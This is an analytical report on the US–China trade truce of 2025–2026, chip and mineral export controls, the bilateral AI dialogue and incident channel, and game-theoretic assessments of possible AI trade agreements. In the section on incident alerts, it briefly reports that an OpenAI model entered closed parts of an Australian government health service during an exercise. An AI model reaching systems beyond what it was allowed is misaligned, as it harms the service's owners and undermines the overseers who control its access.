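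| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US | China | 27 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |

Each government can restore its suspended measures if the other restores its own. If China brought back the mineral ban, for example, the United States could bring back the affiliates rule. Because the suspensions expire on the same date, neither government has to give up its threat before the other does. The deadline also makes retaliation easier, because a government can let its suspension lapse without announcing a new restriction.

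A truce of this kind holds only if both governments expect to renew it. Suppose the truce is worth 1 a month to each government, and a new restriction would bring a one-off gain of 3 but end the truce. With two months left and no prospect of renewal, the truce is worth only 2, so a government gains more by breaking it. If each government expects a 90% chance every month that the truce will continue, keeping it is worth 10, which is more than the gain from a new restriction. Three extensions since May 2025 give both some reason to expect another. But the example assumes that a new restriction would end the truce, and in November 2026 the truce survived one.

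### The Beijing summit of May 2026

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) describes the new purchase promises and two new institutions that came out of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. A Board of Trade would manage trade in "non-sensitive goods", and a Board of Investment would let the two governments discuss investment. China approved an initial purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft. It also promised to buy at least $17 billion of American farm products a year through 2028, with a smaller amount for the rest of 2026, on top of its soybean commitments. Finally, it said it would address American concerns about shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium, and about Chinese limits on sales of rare-earth processing equipment.

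These farm targets are much lower than those of 2020. At about $400 a tonne, the soybeans are worth $10 billion a year, which brings the farm pledges to about $27 billion a year. China bought more than that in an average year under Phase One, even though it missed its target. But in September Bessent said China was falling short on the $17 billion it had pledged to spend on other farm goods. China still charged extra tariffs on many of the goods it had promised to buy.

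The first orders under the aircraft promise came in late November, when a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets, a quarter of the 200 promised. The Straits Times called this Boeing's biggest order from a Chinese airline since 2017.

The White House announced nothing about chips or Taiwan, and no penalty for missed purchases. Limiting the Board of Trade to non-sensitive goods makes agreement easier, but it also excludes AI chips, the machines that make them and probably many critical minerals.

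### The Washington summit of September 2026

*Washington and Beijing extend trade truce despite simmering tensions* (Rao, 2026) reported that expectations were low as Xi began his state visit to Washington, which ran from 23 to 25 September. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng had already agreed on the visit's most concrete result, a two-month extension of the truce to 10 January 2027. Bessent said they had discussed whether they could make a bigger deal instead of "a series of smaller things", but he did not commit to finishing one by the new date.

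Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) and The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026) report the other terms from the two governments' statements:

- The two sides would keep working on lower tariffs for about $30 billion of goods.
- The Board of Trade would oversee this work, and a group on farm trade would meet before the end of 2026.
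- The Americans and Chinese would keep discussing rare earths until shipments "return to appropriate levels", a phrase that sets no number.
- China would import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028.
- The two armed forces would sign a memorandum on communicating in a crisis.
- The governments would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a further dialogue on AI by the end of November.
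- China would consider applications from foreign financial firms to open branches, and the two sides would keep discussing more flights.

The $30 billion applies to trade in each direction (EconoTimes, *US and China seek better tariff terms for $30 billion in goods*, 2026). That is about 7% of what the United States bought from China in 2024 and about 21% of what it sold there. China's list is mostly farm products such as corn, wheat, dairy and meat, and lower tariffs on these would help China meet the $17 billion pledge. The American list is mostly consumer goods, including holiday decorations. Two months later, the cuts were still only planned.

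The Board of Trade also started slowly. The White House said it began operating in the week of the summit, but China's Commerce Ministry dates the board's first meeting, held by video, to 13 November, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Six days after that meeting, Trump credited the board with bringing "greater balance" to trade between the two countries, although it had not yet lowered any tariffs.

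The analyst Drew Thompson, quoted in Open Magazine's *Trump-Xi Summit* (2026), called the summit's result a "respectful, cordial stalemate". Trump said he and Xi had not spent much time on Taiwan. The planned military memorandum may matter more for the risk of war than any of the trade terms, though China's published account of it gave little detail.

### The AI dialogue and the incident channel

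The AI talks grew out of the trade talks. He Lifeng and Bessent held the first round in New York in September, during their eighth round of economic negotiations, according to China's Commerce Ministry, as reported in Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. This gives AI a regular place on the agenda of two senior officials who already know each other. It may also tie the AI talks to the truce, so that if the truce collapsed, the two governments would lose a way to explain accidents to each other when they needed it.

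The leaders then agreed to continue the dialogue and create a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). But neither government has published a definition of an incident. It is also unclear what information an alert would contain (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

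The two governments use different names for the technology. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but China's Foreign Ministry announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference matters if one government wants to discuss only the most advanced systems and the other means AI in general.

Bessent expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release and keep people in charge of them, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary mentioned neither subject. Some American officials also want to keep the talks narrow. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that the talks must not "drift toward global governance".

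EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports Christopher LaRoche's objection, made in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that without shared criteria for when to send an alert and how to respond to one, officials could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI model entered parts of an Australian government health statistics service that were closed to the public during an internal exercise. If the service had been Chinese, the published terms would not have specified whether American officials should report the incident or whether Chinese officials should believe the explanation.

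It is unclear whether the second round of the dialogue took place. Bessent had planned to hold it in Shenzhen alongside the November Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. By 17 November the governments had not announced a date, and accounts of the Trump–Xi meeting two days later describe the presidents discussing AI but do not mention a separate session of officials.

Trump and Xi reached one understanding on AI in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. This goes beyond the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Bessent described the understanding once as covering "any military decisions" and once as covering only major military actions. Under the narrower version, an autonomous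 drone could still fire on a ship without a person's approval. Bessent did not describe any way to check compliance.

At the same meeting, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might hold the technology back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). These positions are compatible with a hotline but leave less room for a binding agreement on which systems companies may build.

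### Why China held back in November 2026

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States issued its rule on rented compute. China's Commerce Ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two leaders and warned of countermeasures. Yet on 24 November, three days before its pause on the mineral ban was due to expire, the ministry extended the pause to 10 January.

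The new rule did not breach the published terms of the truce. The only American export control in the White House's 2025 list of those terms was the affiliates rule, which the United States had suspended. It had just extended that suspension too, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026). Xi may have understood Trump to have promised more in private, but nobody outside the talks can check that.

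China retaliated quickly against the affiliates rule in September 2025, even though a truce was in force then too. Any explanation of its restraint in 2026 therefore has to account for what had changed since.

The deal itself may partly explain why China extended the mineral pause. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, told The Straits Times that China wanted to uphold what the two presidents had agreed. China had also accepted the January date in September, so the extension brought the pause into line with the rest of the truce. But a truce alone did not stop China from retaliating in 2025, and the United States issued the rule despite this one.

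China also had more to lose than in 2025. If it had brought back the mineral ban, the United States could have revived the affiliates rule, which was not yet a bargaining chip when China first retaliated. The United States remained vulnerable too, since it was still asking for more rare earths.

China lost little by waiting, because existing data centres have until February 2027 to get licences under the new rule. Chinese officials can decide in January what to do about the truce, before the rule fully affects those centres. Zhou said the response would depend on the harm to Chinese companies. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said China was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce, but retained a "re-escalation switch" in case the United States went further.

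China also had a domestic reason to wait. Xi is still purging senior officials ahead of the 2027 leadership congress, so a new trade war would come at a bad time. Zhou said that American agencies have "different practices", which suggests that China saw the rule as a product of Washington's internal disputes rather than Trump's settled policy.

The last explanation is the relationship between the two presidents. In Shenzhen Trump told Xi that "as long as you and I are in charge" the two countries would never have a problem. Trump also pressed Nvidia to bring back Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive during the company's November scandal and favours selling advanced chips to China. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thinks this reassured Chinese leaders that Trump believes in technology exports. Wilder suspects that China had planned the extension before Huang's return but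 announced it early as a message to Trump. Zhao denies that the extension was a reward for Huang's return, and The Straits Times found no evidence that the two were connected.

Mutual vulnerability, combined with how little China loses by waiting, is the most convincing of these explanations because it best accounts for the difference between 2025 and 2026. The presidents' relationship probably helped China see the rule as a problem that Trump might fix. But observers may overestimate the relationship's influence, because they can see warm meetings but not officials' calculations about minerals and chips. A better test will come when Chinese companies start losing access to overseas data centres. If China is mainly waiting to see how much the rule hurts it, it should then retaliate even if the two presidents are still on good terms.

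### What the deals did for chip controls

None of these agreements removed an existing American limit on the performance of chips sold to China. By suspending the six-week-old affiliates rule, the truce prevented an expansion of the blacklist but did not loosen the main controls. The largest relaxation, the approval of Nvidia's H200, was a separate decision by the Trump administration. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy, and that Chinese companies had ordered few.

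The truce may have delayed new controls, but the evidence for this is weak. The United States went nearly 14 months without a broad new technology restriction aimed at China, between the affiliates rule in September 2025 and the rented-compute rule in November 2026, after issuing three in the first nine months of 2025. But almost the same amount of time passed between the chip rules of October 2023 and those of December 2024, and no truce was in force during that period.

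American companies gained more certain protection. China promised to end its investigations of American chip firms, and its pause on the mineral ban helps their suppliers. The deals have limited China's use of its chokepoints somewhat more than they have limited America's use of its own. One would expect this if the United States treats its main chip controls as security policy and China treats much of its mineral policy as leverage.

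The next meeting is the G20 summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December. Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026) reported on 5 December that Trump had said Xi would attend. The two presidents still have to complete the $30 billion of tariff cuts and decide what happens to the truce, which expires 26 days after the summit. A US investigation into excess capacity in Chinese manufacturing is due to finish by the end of the year and could lead to new tariffs. People familiar with the plans told The Straits Times that total tariffs would stay within the levels agreed with China.

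## Proposals for agreements that would limit AI trade restrictions

The United States rejects outside rulings on security, and China bargains with minerals instead of pursuing its WTO case. Any agreement between them on chips or minerals will therefore last only while each government gains more by keeping it than by breaking it. Game theorists study such agreements with repeated games, in which two players face the same choice many times and can punish each other for earlier cheating.

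Suppose the two governments agree not to cut off each other's supplies. Each gets a payoff of 3 in every round that both keep the deal. A government that cheats gets 5 for one round, because it withholds its own goods while still receiving the other's. The other government then retaliates, both restrict trade permanently, and each gets 1 per round. Both value a gain in the next round at 90% of the same gain now.

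- Keeping the deal is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30.
- Cheating is worth 5 + 0.9 × 1/(1 − 0.9) = 14.

Neither government cheats, although no court would punish it for doing so. Cheating is worthwhile only if a government cares less than half as much about the next round as about this one, which means its discount factor d is below (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5.

This assumes that the victim notices at once. If cheating stays hidden for n rounds, it is worth 50 − 40 × 0.9ⁿ, which is 20.8 for three rounds and 30.9 for seven. A government that could hide its cheating for seven rounds would do better to cheat, so verification matters even between patient governments.

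AI adds a prize that ordinary trade lacks. Suppose cheating also has a probability q of bringing a decisive lead, worth 100 from the next round on instead of the 10 that permanent mutual restriction is worth. Cheating is then worth

5 + 0.9 × [100q + 10(1 − q)] = 14 + 81q.

The deal fails once q passes 16/81, or about 20%. Retaliation then no longer deters cheating because, as Patell and Guest argue, a state with a decisive lead may not need to care how others treat it. The outcome depends on what leaders believe q to be, whether or not such a lead is possible. Treaties should therefore hold best for goods that nobody expects to decide the AI race, such as magnets and older chips, and worst for the most advanced AI chips.

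The table compares six kinds of proposal.

| Proposal | Who could check it | What a breach would look like | Would a security exception swallow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow controls that expire | Anyone who reads the rules | A control that outlives its stated conditions | Not the expiry dates, but officials could issue a new control |
| Assured access to ordinary chips | Exporters, officials or outside auditors | Refused licences, or resale to the armed forces | Yes, unless the text lists the permitted reasons |
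| Mutual limits on cut-offs | Both governments, from customs records | A sudden fall in shipments, or licences that never arrive | Yes, but the other side could retaliate |
| Tariff-free AI goods | Any importer | A new tariff | Probably, since the United States already defends tariffs this way |
| Shared gains from AI | Nobody yet | The winner keeps its best systems to itself | Yes, when the loser could do least about it |
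| Trade concessions for AI safety | Inspectors, safety institutes and chips that report their location | A hidden data centre or training run | Less easily, since security is the purpose of the deal |

### Controls with an end date

Pham and Scholten favour giving controls expiry dates and conditions for removal, and would limit them to technology with direct military uses. They also want American officials to tell China which actions would bring retaliation and which reversals would earn relief. At present nobody could specify those reversals. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) points out that neither the Biden nor the Trump administration explained how secure a lead the United States would need before relaxing its controls.

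Triolo's *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* makes the most specific proposal for narrowing the Biden administration's export controls, which were promised as strict limits on a few technologies. The 2022 rules treated 14- and 16-nanometre logic chips as advanced when leading factories were already making 7- and 5-nanometre ones. Triolo would move the threshold to 3 or 2 nanometres, and would set the one for AI processors at Nvidia's Rubin design, due in late 2026, or Feynman, due in 2028. A standing panel of industry experts would help officials keep the limits up to date. A chip would then leave the control list when it fell far enough behind the frontier, regardless of relations between the US and China.

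A condition based on chip generations is much easier to check than a promise that China's armed forces will not use AI chips, because both governments can look up a chip's generation. However, such a condition has no precedent in earlier treaties. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), which compares conditions for ending an AI agreement, predicts that states will have more confidence in conditions that have worked before.

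The main weakness is the United States' sole power to set and change the scale. A sliding limit on each chip also doesn't restrict how many chips China can buy. Triolo would go further and lift all controls on memory. He says they have held back South Korean factories in China during a worldwide shortage and given Chinese toolmakers a protected market in which to learn. But this would include the controls on high-bandwidth memory, probably the tightest limit on China's output of AI chips, so the United States would give up much more than it would by letting controls on older processors expire.

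### Assured supplies of ordinary chips

In 2022, Copeland proposed a bargain in which China would be assured of Taiwanese chips, but not of the machines to make them, and would end practices such as subsidies and the theft of technology. He conceded that open trade can help a dependent country catch up and become a long-term threat, so he wanted terms under which both countries grew and neither feared a steep relative decline. An agreement on chips could, for example, set a fixed lag of a generation or two.

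The assurance of access makes sense if the United States wants to deter an invasion of Taiwan, but not if it wants to weaken China's forces before a war. Fishman (2026), in *How to Fight an Economic War*, explains that for deterrence, the United States should make China more dependent on American technology now and hold the threat of a cut-off in reserve. To weaken China's forces, it should cut off the technology before a war starts. Even for deterrence, the assurance cannot be unconditional, because the threat works only if the United States may stop deliveries after an attack. The agreement would have to name the events that end the assurance, and an invasion or a blockade would be a much clearer trigger than "national security".

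The United States would also want to know where the chips went. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes ways to check where chips are, who has them, and what the users do with them. These checks could be ready in about a year, and American officials, exporters or accredited auditors could carry them out. Checking use is probably the hardest, since a weapons laboratory and an online shop can run similar calculations on the same chip. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), present controls already assume that someone can check users after a sale and detect diversion through third countries, but they provide no means of doing either.

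*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses mechanisms inside chips that could eventually let a buyer prove it was obeying the terms of its licence. Many buyers in third countries might welcome them, because the United States restricts sales there mainly for fear that the chips will be resold to China. An exporting government can impose such a mechanism on its own, but a treaty needs one that both sides trust. Chinese regulators already suspected the H20 of being insecure, so they would be unlikely to accept an American mechanism that they could not inspect.

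Another option is to guarantee China's access only to chips that run finished models efficiently but train new ones badly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers such "inference-only" chips and warns that a determined owner could probably adapt existing ones for training. Limiting the guarantee to these chips would also do little to address military worries, because armed forces can use finished models to plan attacks or break into networks.

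The H200 episode raises a more basic doubt about whether China wants the assurance. If Chinese leaders do not expect a future president to keep the promise, it will not persuade them to buy the chips and will do little to improve their trade expectations.

### Mutual limits on chip and mineral cut-offs

The two governments have already made a deal to lift such cut-offs. According to CSIS, China stopped rare earth exports in May 2025 after the US Commerce Department issued guidance on Huawei's chips. The United States then restricted exports of chip design software and of ethane, a raw material for plastics with no clear connection to security. In June each side withdrew its measures, and the United States promised, at least implicitly, not to issue new export controls on China, but three months later it issued the affiliates rule.

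CSIS proposes replacing these swaps with agreed rules for the controls. The two governments would negotiate standards for adding products to control lists, listing and delisting companies, checking buyers, and applying rules in third countries. Both would benefit because each has copied the other's methods and is now harmed by them.

A complete cut-off would be easy to detect. After China restricted exports to Japan in January 2026, its shipments of the controlled products to Japan fell by 43% in two months, and its rare earth shipments fell by 78%. It is harder to tell whether slow licensing breaks an agreement. In a CSIS survey of semiconductor and information technology companies in March 2026, 56% reported American licence reviews that averaged more than 180 days. Officials could break a promise by letting applications pile up, and the other government could not tell whether the delays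 were deliberate or caused by understaffing. An agreement would therefore need deadlines for licences, or minimum quantities.

The present arrangements have neither. In May 2026 the White House announced that China would address shortages of rare earths, but S&P Global's *US says China agreed to address rare earth supply concerns* (2026) noted that Beijing's follow-up statements did not mention the promise. According to China Policy's *PRC-US tariff dispute remains in a truce phase, not final settlement*, China says it runs its mineral controls under domestic law and reviews civilian applications that comply. On that basis, China could withhold half the shipments and still claim to have kept its word.

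The deal would have to exclude military buyers. Triolo quotes a senior Chinese trade official who objected to rare earths "coming back to us in missile guidance systems", and Triolo thinks China may never license sales for military use. If China supplied minerals and the United States supplied chips, both only for civilian use, the deal would at least be symmetrical. But magnets are even harder to trace than chips, and the United States would be accepting a distinction between civilian and military buyers that it treats as unworkable in its own chip controls.

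The balance behind such a deal may not last either. Asia Society's *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium on Trade* warns that if one side sheds its main vulnerabilities first, it removes the mutual threat that keeps the peace between them. In the repeated game, a country self-sufficient enough to get 2.8 a round from mutual restriction, instead of 1, would get 30.2 by cheating, slightly more than by keeping the deal. Both governments are trying to reach that position. An agreement renegotiated after five years might survive this better than a permanent one, because its terms could be adjusted as the balance changed.

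### Tariff-free trade in AI goods

A promise not to impose tariffs on servers, optical fibre or cooling equipment would be the easiest of the six to verify, since customs offices publish their tariffs and importers complain when they rise. The Information Technology Agreement already covers much of this, so a new agreement would mainly restore commitments that the two countries have stopped observing and add newer products.

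The two governments are not working on that. The Board of Trade's planned tariff cuts cover only "non-sensitive" goods. South China Morning Post's *How drones, tariffs and rare earths could test US-China detente* reports that the US Trade Representative asked companies to suggest such goods less than three weeks after the May 2026 summit. On the same day, the Trade Representative proposed new duties on 60 economies, including China, after an investigation of forced labour. American tariff promises became slightly more believable in February 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that President Trump had imposed under an emergency powers law, as Fishman notes. But other laws still let a president raise tariffs.

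Removing these tariffs would help data centre builders but leave the export controls, the main dispute, in place. It could matter more as part of a broader settlement. *The Case for a Grand Bargain Between America and China*, in Foreign Affairs, argues that such a settlement would keep the United States open to Chinese investment and supplied with Chinese goods it cannot easily replace, while helping to avoid a war in the western Pacific. The essay acknowledges that the details would be hardest to work out where the two countries disagree most, and advanced chips are surely one of those areas.

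### Sharing the gains from AI

The race models imply that a country would have less reason to cheat to come first if it could count on using the winner's AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals for sharing AI's benefits, including joint international laboratories and the transfer of AI resources to countries that are behind. Most of these proposals aim to persuade smaller states to sign an agreement, though leading states might also join to enlarge their market. Between the United States and China, sharing would serve more as insurance for whichever country lost the race.

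The difficulty is that the winner would have to keep its promise just when it no longer needs the loser's goodwill. Patell and Guest suggest a deposit. The United States would place assets in escrow, beyond its own control, and recover them only if it honoured its commitment to restraint. A deposit could also back a promise to share. In the repeated game, a 30% chance of a decisive lead makes cheating worth 38.3, so a deposit of 8.4 would sustain the deal if the cheat were certain to lose it. If the lead were certain, the deposit would have to exceed 65, more than twice what the deal is worth.

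Patell and Guest acknowledge that governments have hardly any experience with such deposits. It is also unclear who could hold the assets, because a country powerful enough to ignore its promise might also be able to take its deposit back.

### Trade concessions for AI safety commitments

Several proposals would give states access to chips in return for accepting limits on dangerous AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would not export large quantities of the best chips to any state that had not met the safeguards of a new international AI agency. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a similar scheme, in which an international body would certify states, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

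The South China Morning Post opinion article *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* argues that the 2025 trade talks should lead to a conditional treaty, which would limit AI development only when models came close to posing a global threat. A network of safety institutes that included China would judge when models had reached that point. Rules on computing power would then apply equally to both countries and replace the American controls.

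*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes much further, proposing that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence at all. The two countries would be the first members of the coalition's governing council, and each would check the other's compliance independently as well as through the agreement.

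Unlike the purely commercial plans, these offer China a rule that also binds the United States. In return, the United States would get inspections, and the chips themselves could help with those. Avellar and Grunewald note that methods for checking exports could later be used to monitor an international agreement on AI. A Chinese data centre full of registered American chips would be easier to monitor than one full of Huawei chips, so export controls that push China towards its own chips also make a later safety agreement harder to verify.

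The most serious weakness is that a country that leaves the agreement keeps the chips it has received. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers a shared export list, with licences from an international authority, and finds that this system would be difficult to protect against a member that decides to break the deal. Delivering the chips in instalments would limit the loss, because chips age and each new delivery would depend on compliance.

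Offering China access to chips may also win fewer concessions than supporters hope. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chip and hardware controls alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI, and a country that expects to manage without American chips will not concede much to get them. CSIS objects to bargaining with controls at all, because allies will not join restrictions that the United States may trade away the next month. That objection is strong if the United States would be trading controls for soybean purchases, but weaker if it would get a verified limit on dangerous AI, since it would then be exchanging one security measure for another.

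### What the legislatures would accept

The process is simpler in China. The Commerce Ministry issues mineral controls with the approval of the State Council, China's cabinet. Geopolitechs' *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls* describes this process for the October 2025 rules. The legislature would almost certainly ratify any agreement Xi signed, so a Chinese commitment would be easy to obtain but just as easy for China to withdraw.

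The US Congress is moving towards more trade restrictions, contrary to all these proposals. On 8 December 2026 negotiators released a defence bill containing three acts on chip exports to China, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Both chambers had yet to hold final votes. The Chip Security Act aims to stop smuggling, and the MATCH Act concerns chipmaking machines. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review sales of advanced AI chips to adversaries as it has reviewed arms sales since 1976, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance*.

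The acts have support in both parties. Sponsors of the Senate version of AI OVERWATCH include the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren (FDD Action, 2026). *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) describes a long-standing bipartisan consensus on restricting chips, which the Trump administration upset by allowing sales. A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, so one that guaranteed China advanced chips or shared the gains from American AI would have almost no chance at present. Tariff cuts and mutual limits on trade cut-offs have a better chance, because a president can do much of this without a vote in Congress.

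Agreements made without Congress are easier to reach but also easier for the next president to end. AI OVERWATCH could have an unexpected benefit, because if Congress had reviewed a class of older chips and let the sales proceed, Chinese buyers would have more reason to trust the supply than if it depended on one president's word.

Existing laws limit a president's power to sanction food, medicine and informational materials. As a stronger legal guarantee, Fishman suggests adding other sectors that no president could restrict without congressional approval. He wants to stop careless sanctions from driving customers away from the United States. A similar law covering ordinary chips or design software would also reassure China for longer than a truce can.

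### The case against a trade treaty

Many American officials think that export controls protect the peace and that a treaty would weaken those controls. Sullivan said in The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) that strong controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment "should not be up for negotiation". Senator Jim Banks (2026), a sponsor of the Senate bill, compared the contest with China to a war, in which "you don't give your enemy your best weapons and technologies". FDD Action argues that American chips must never power the AI systems of China's armed forces and intelligence services.

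This is a serious objection for advanced chips, and the repeated game supports it. A buyer's promise to behave is least reliable when a shipment could help it gain a decisive lead, which is also when the promise matters most. The wider claim that any trade treaty would finance a rival's army depends on the size of the trade. The tariff cuts under discussion cover about $30 billion of Chinese goods, such as holiday decorations. That is roughly 0.15% of China's economy of about $20 trillion, too little to noticeably change its military budget. Decades of open trade could change it, as Copeland concedes, but the US economy would grow from that trade too.

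Fishman makes a more careful case for confrontation. In his view, American chokepoints in finance, chip technology and jet engines are far harder to replace than China's in rare earths, so accepting a standstill would give Beijing a veto over American policy. He wants the United States to prepare threats that would make China back down, and to work with its allies to reduce its own dependence. His example is ZTE, which stopped its main operations within weeks of losing American parts in 2018 and survived only because Xi asked Trump for a reprieve. But by 2025 China had rare earth controls ready, which it lacked in 2018, and the United States withdrew the affiliates rule. Better chokepoints also would not raise America's low tolerance for economic pain, which Fishman himself identifies as its main weakness.

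Other critics think trade is the wrong subject for an agreement. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a prize essay, argues that tariffs and export controls failed because too many companies could reroute their business. Between 2017 and 2024, China's share of direct American imports fell by eight percentage points, while total imports kept rising as companies bought from countries such as Vietnam and Mexico. But the most advanced AI models come from perhaps two dozen organisations, which governments can identify. The essay proposes starting with common tests for dangerous abilities, then banning AI systems that improve themselves without human approval, help to design weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks on their own.

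Two dozen laboratories are easier to supervise than thousands of chip traders. But the essay's claim that no company could get around an agreed standard is too confident, because a laboratory can hide a model from the testers. The essay also acknowledges that both governments soon lose control of models that anyone can download.

The repeated game gives another reason to put safety first. The example valued a decisive lead at 100 by assuming that nothing went wrong. Suppose instead that rushing to get the lead carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe valued at −200. The lead is then worth 55 on average, and the deal fails only if the chance of getting it is above about 40%, rather than about 20%. If the catastrophe is valued at −500, the lead is worth no more than mutual restriction, and neither government can gain by cheating. Convincing both governments of the danger could therefore help a trade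 agreement more than any of its clauses, provided that each believed the other was convinced.

Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes keeping talks on AI risks separate from any bargaining. Officials would regularly share their assessments of specific risks and their methods for reducing them, and might commit to contacting each other when something urgent happened. The dialogue would not be binding, but neither side would have a concession to withdraw in response to a new chip rule or mineral ban. The current AI talks, which trade negotiators lead, lack that protection.
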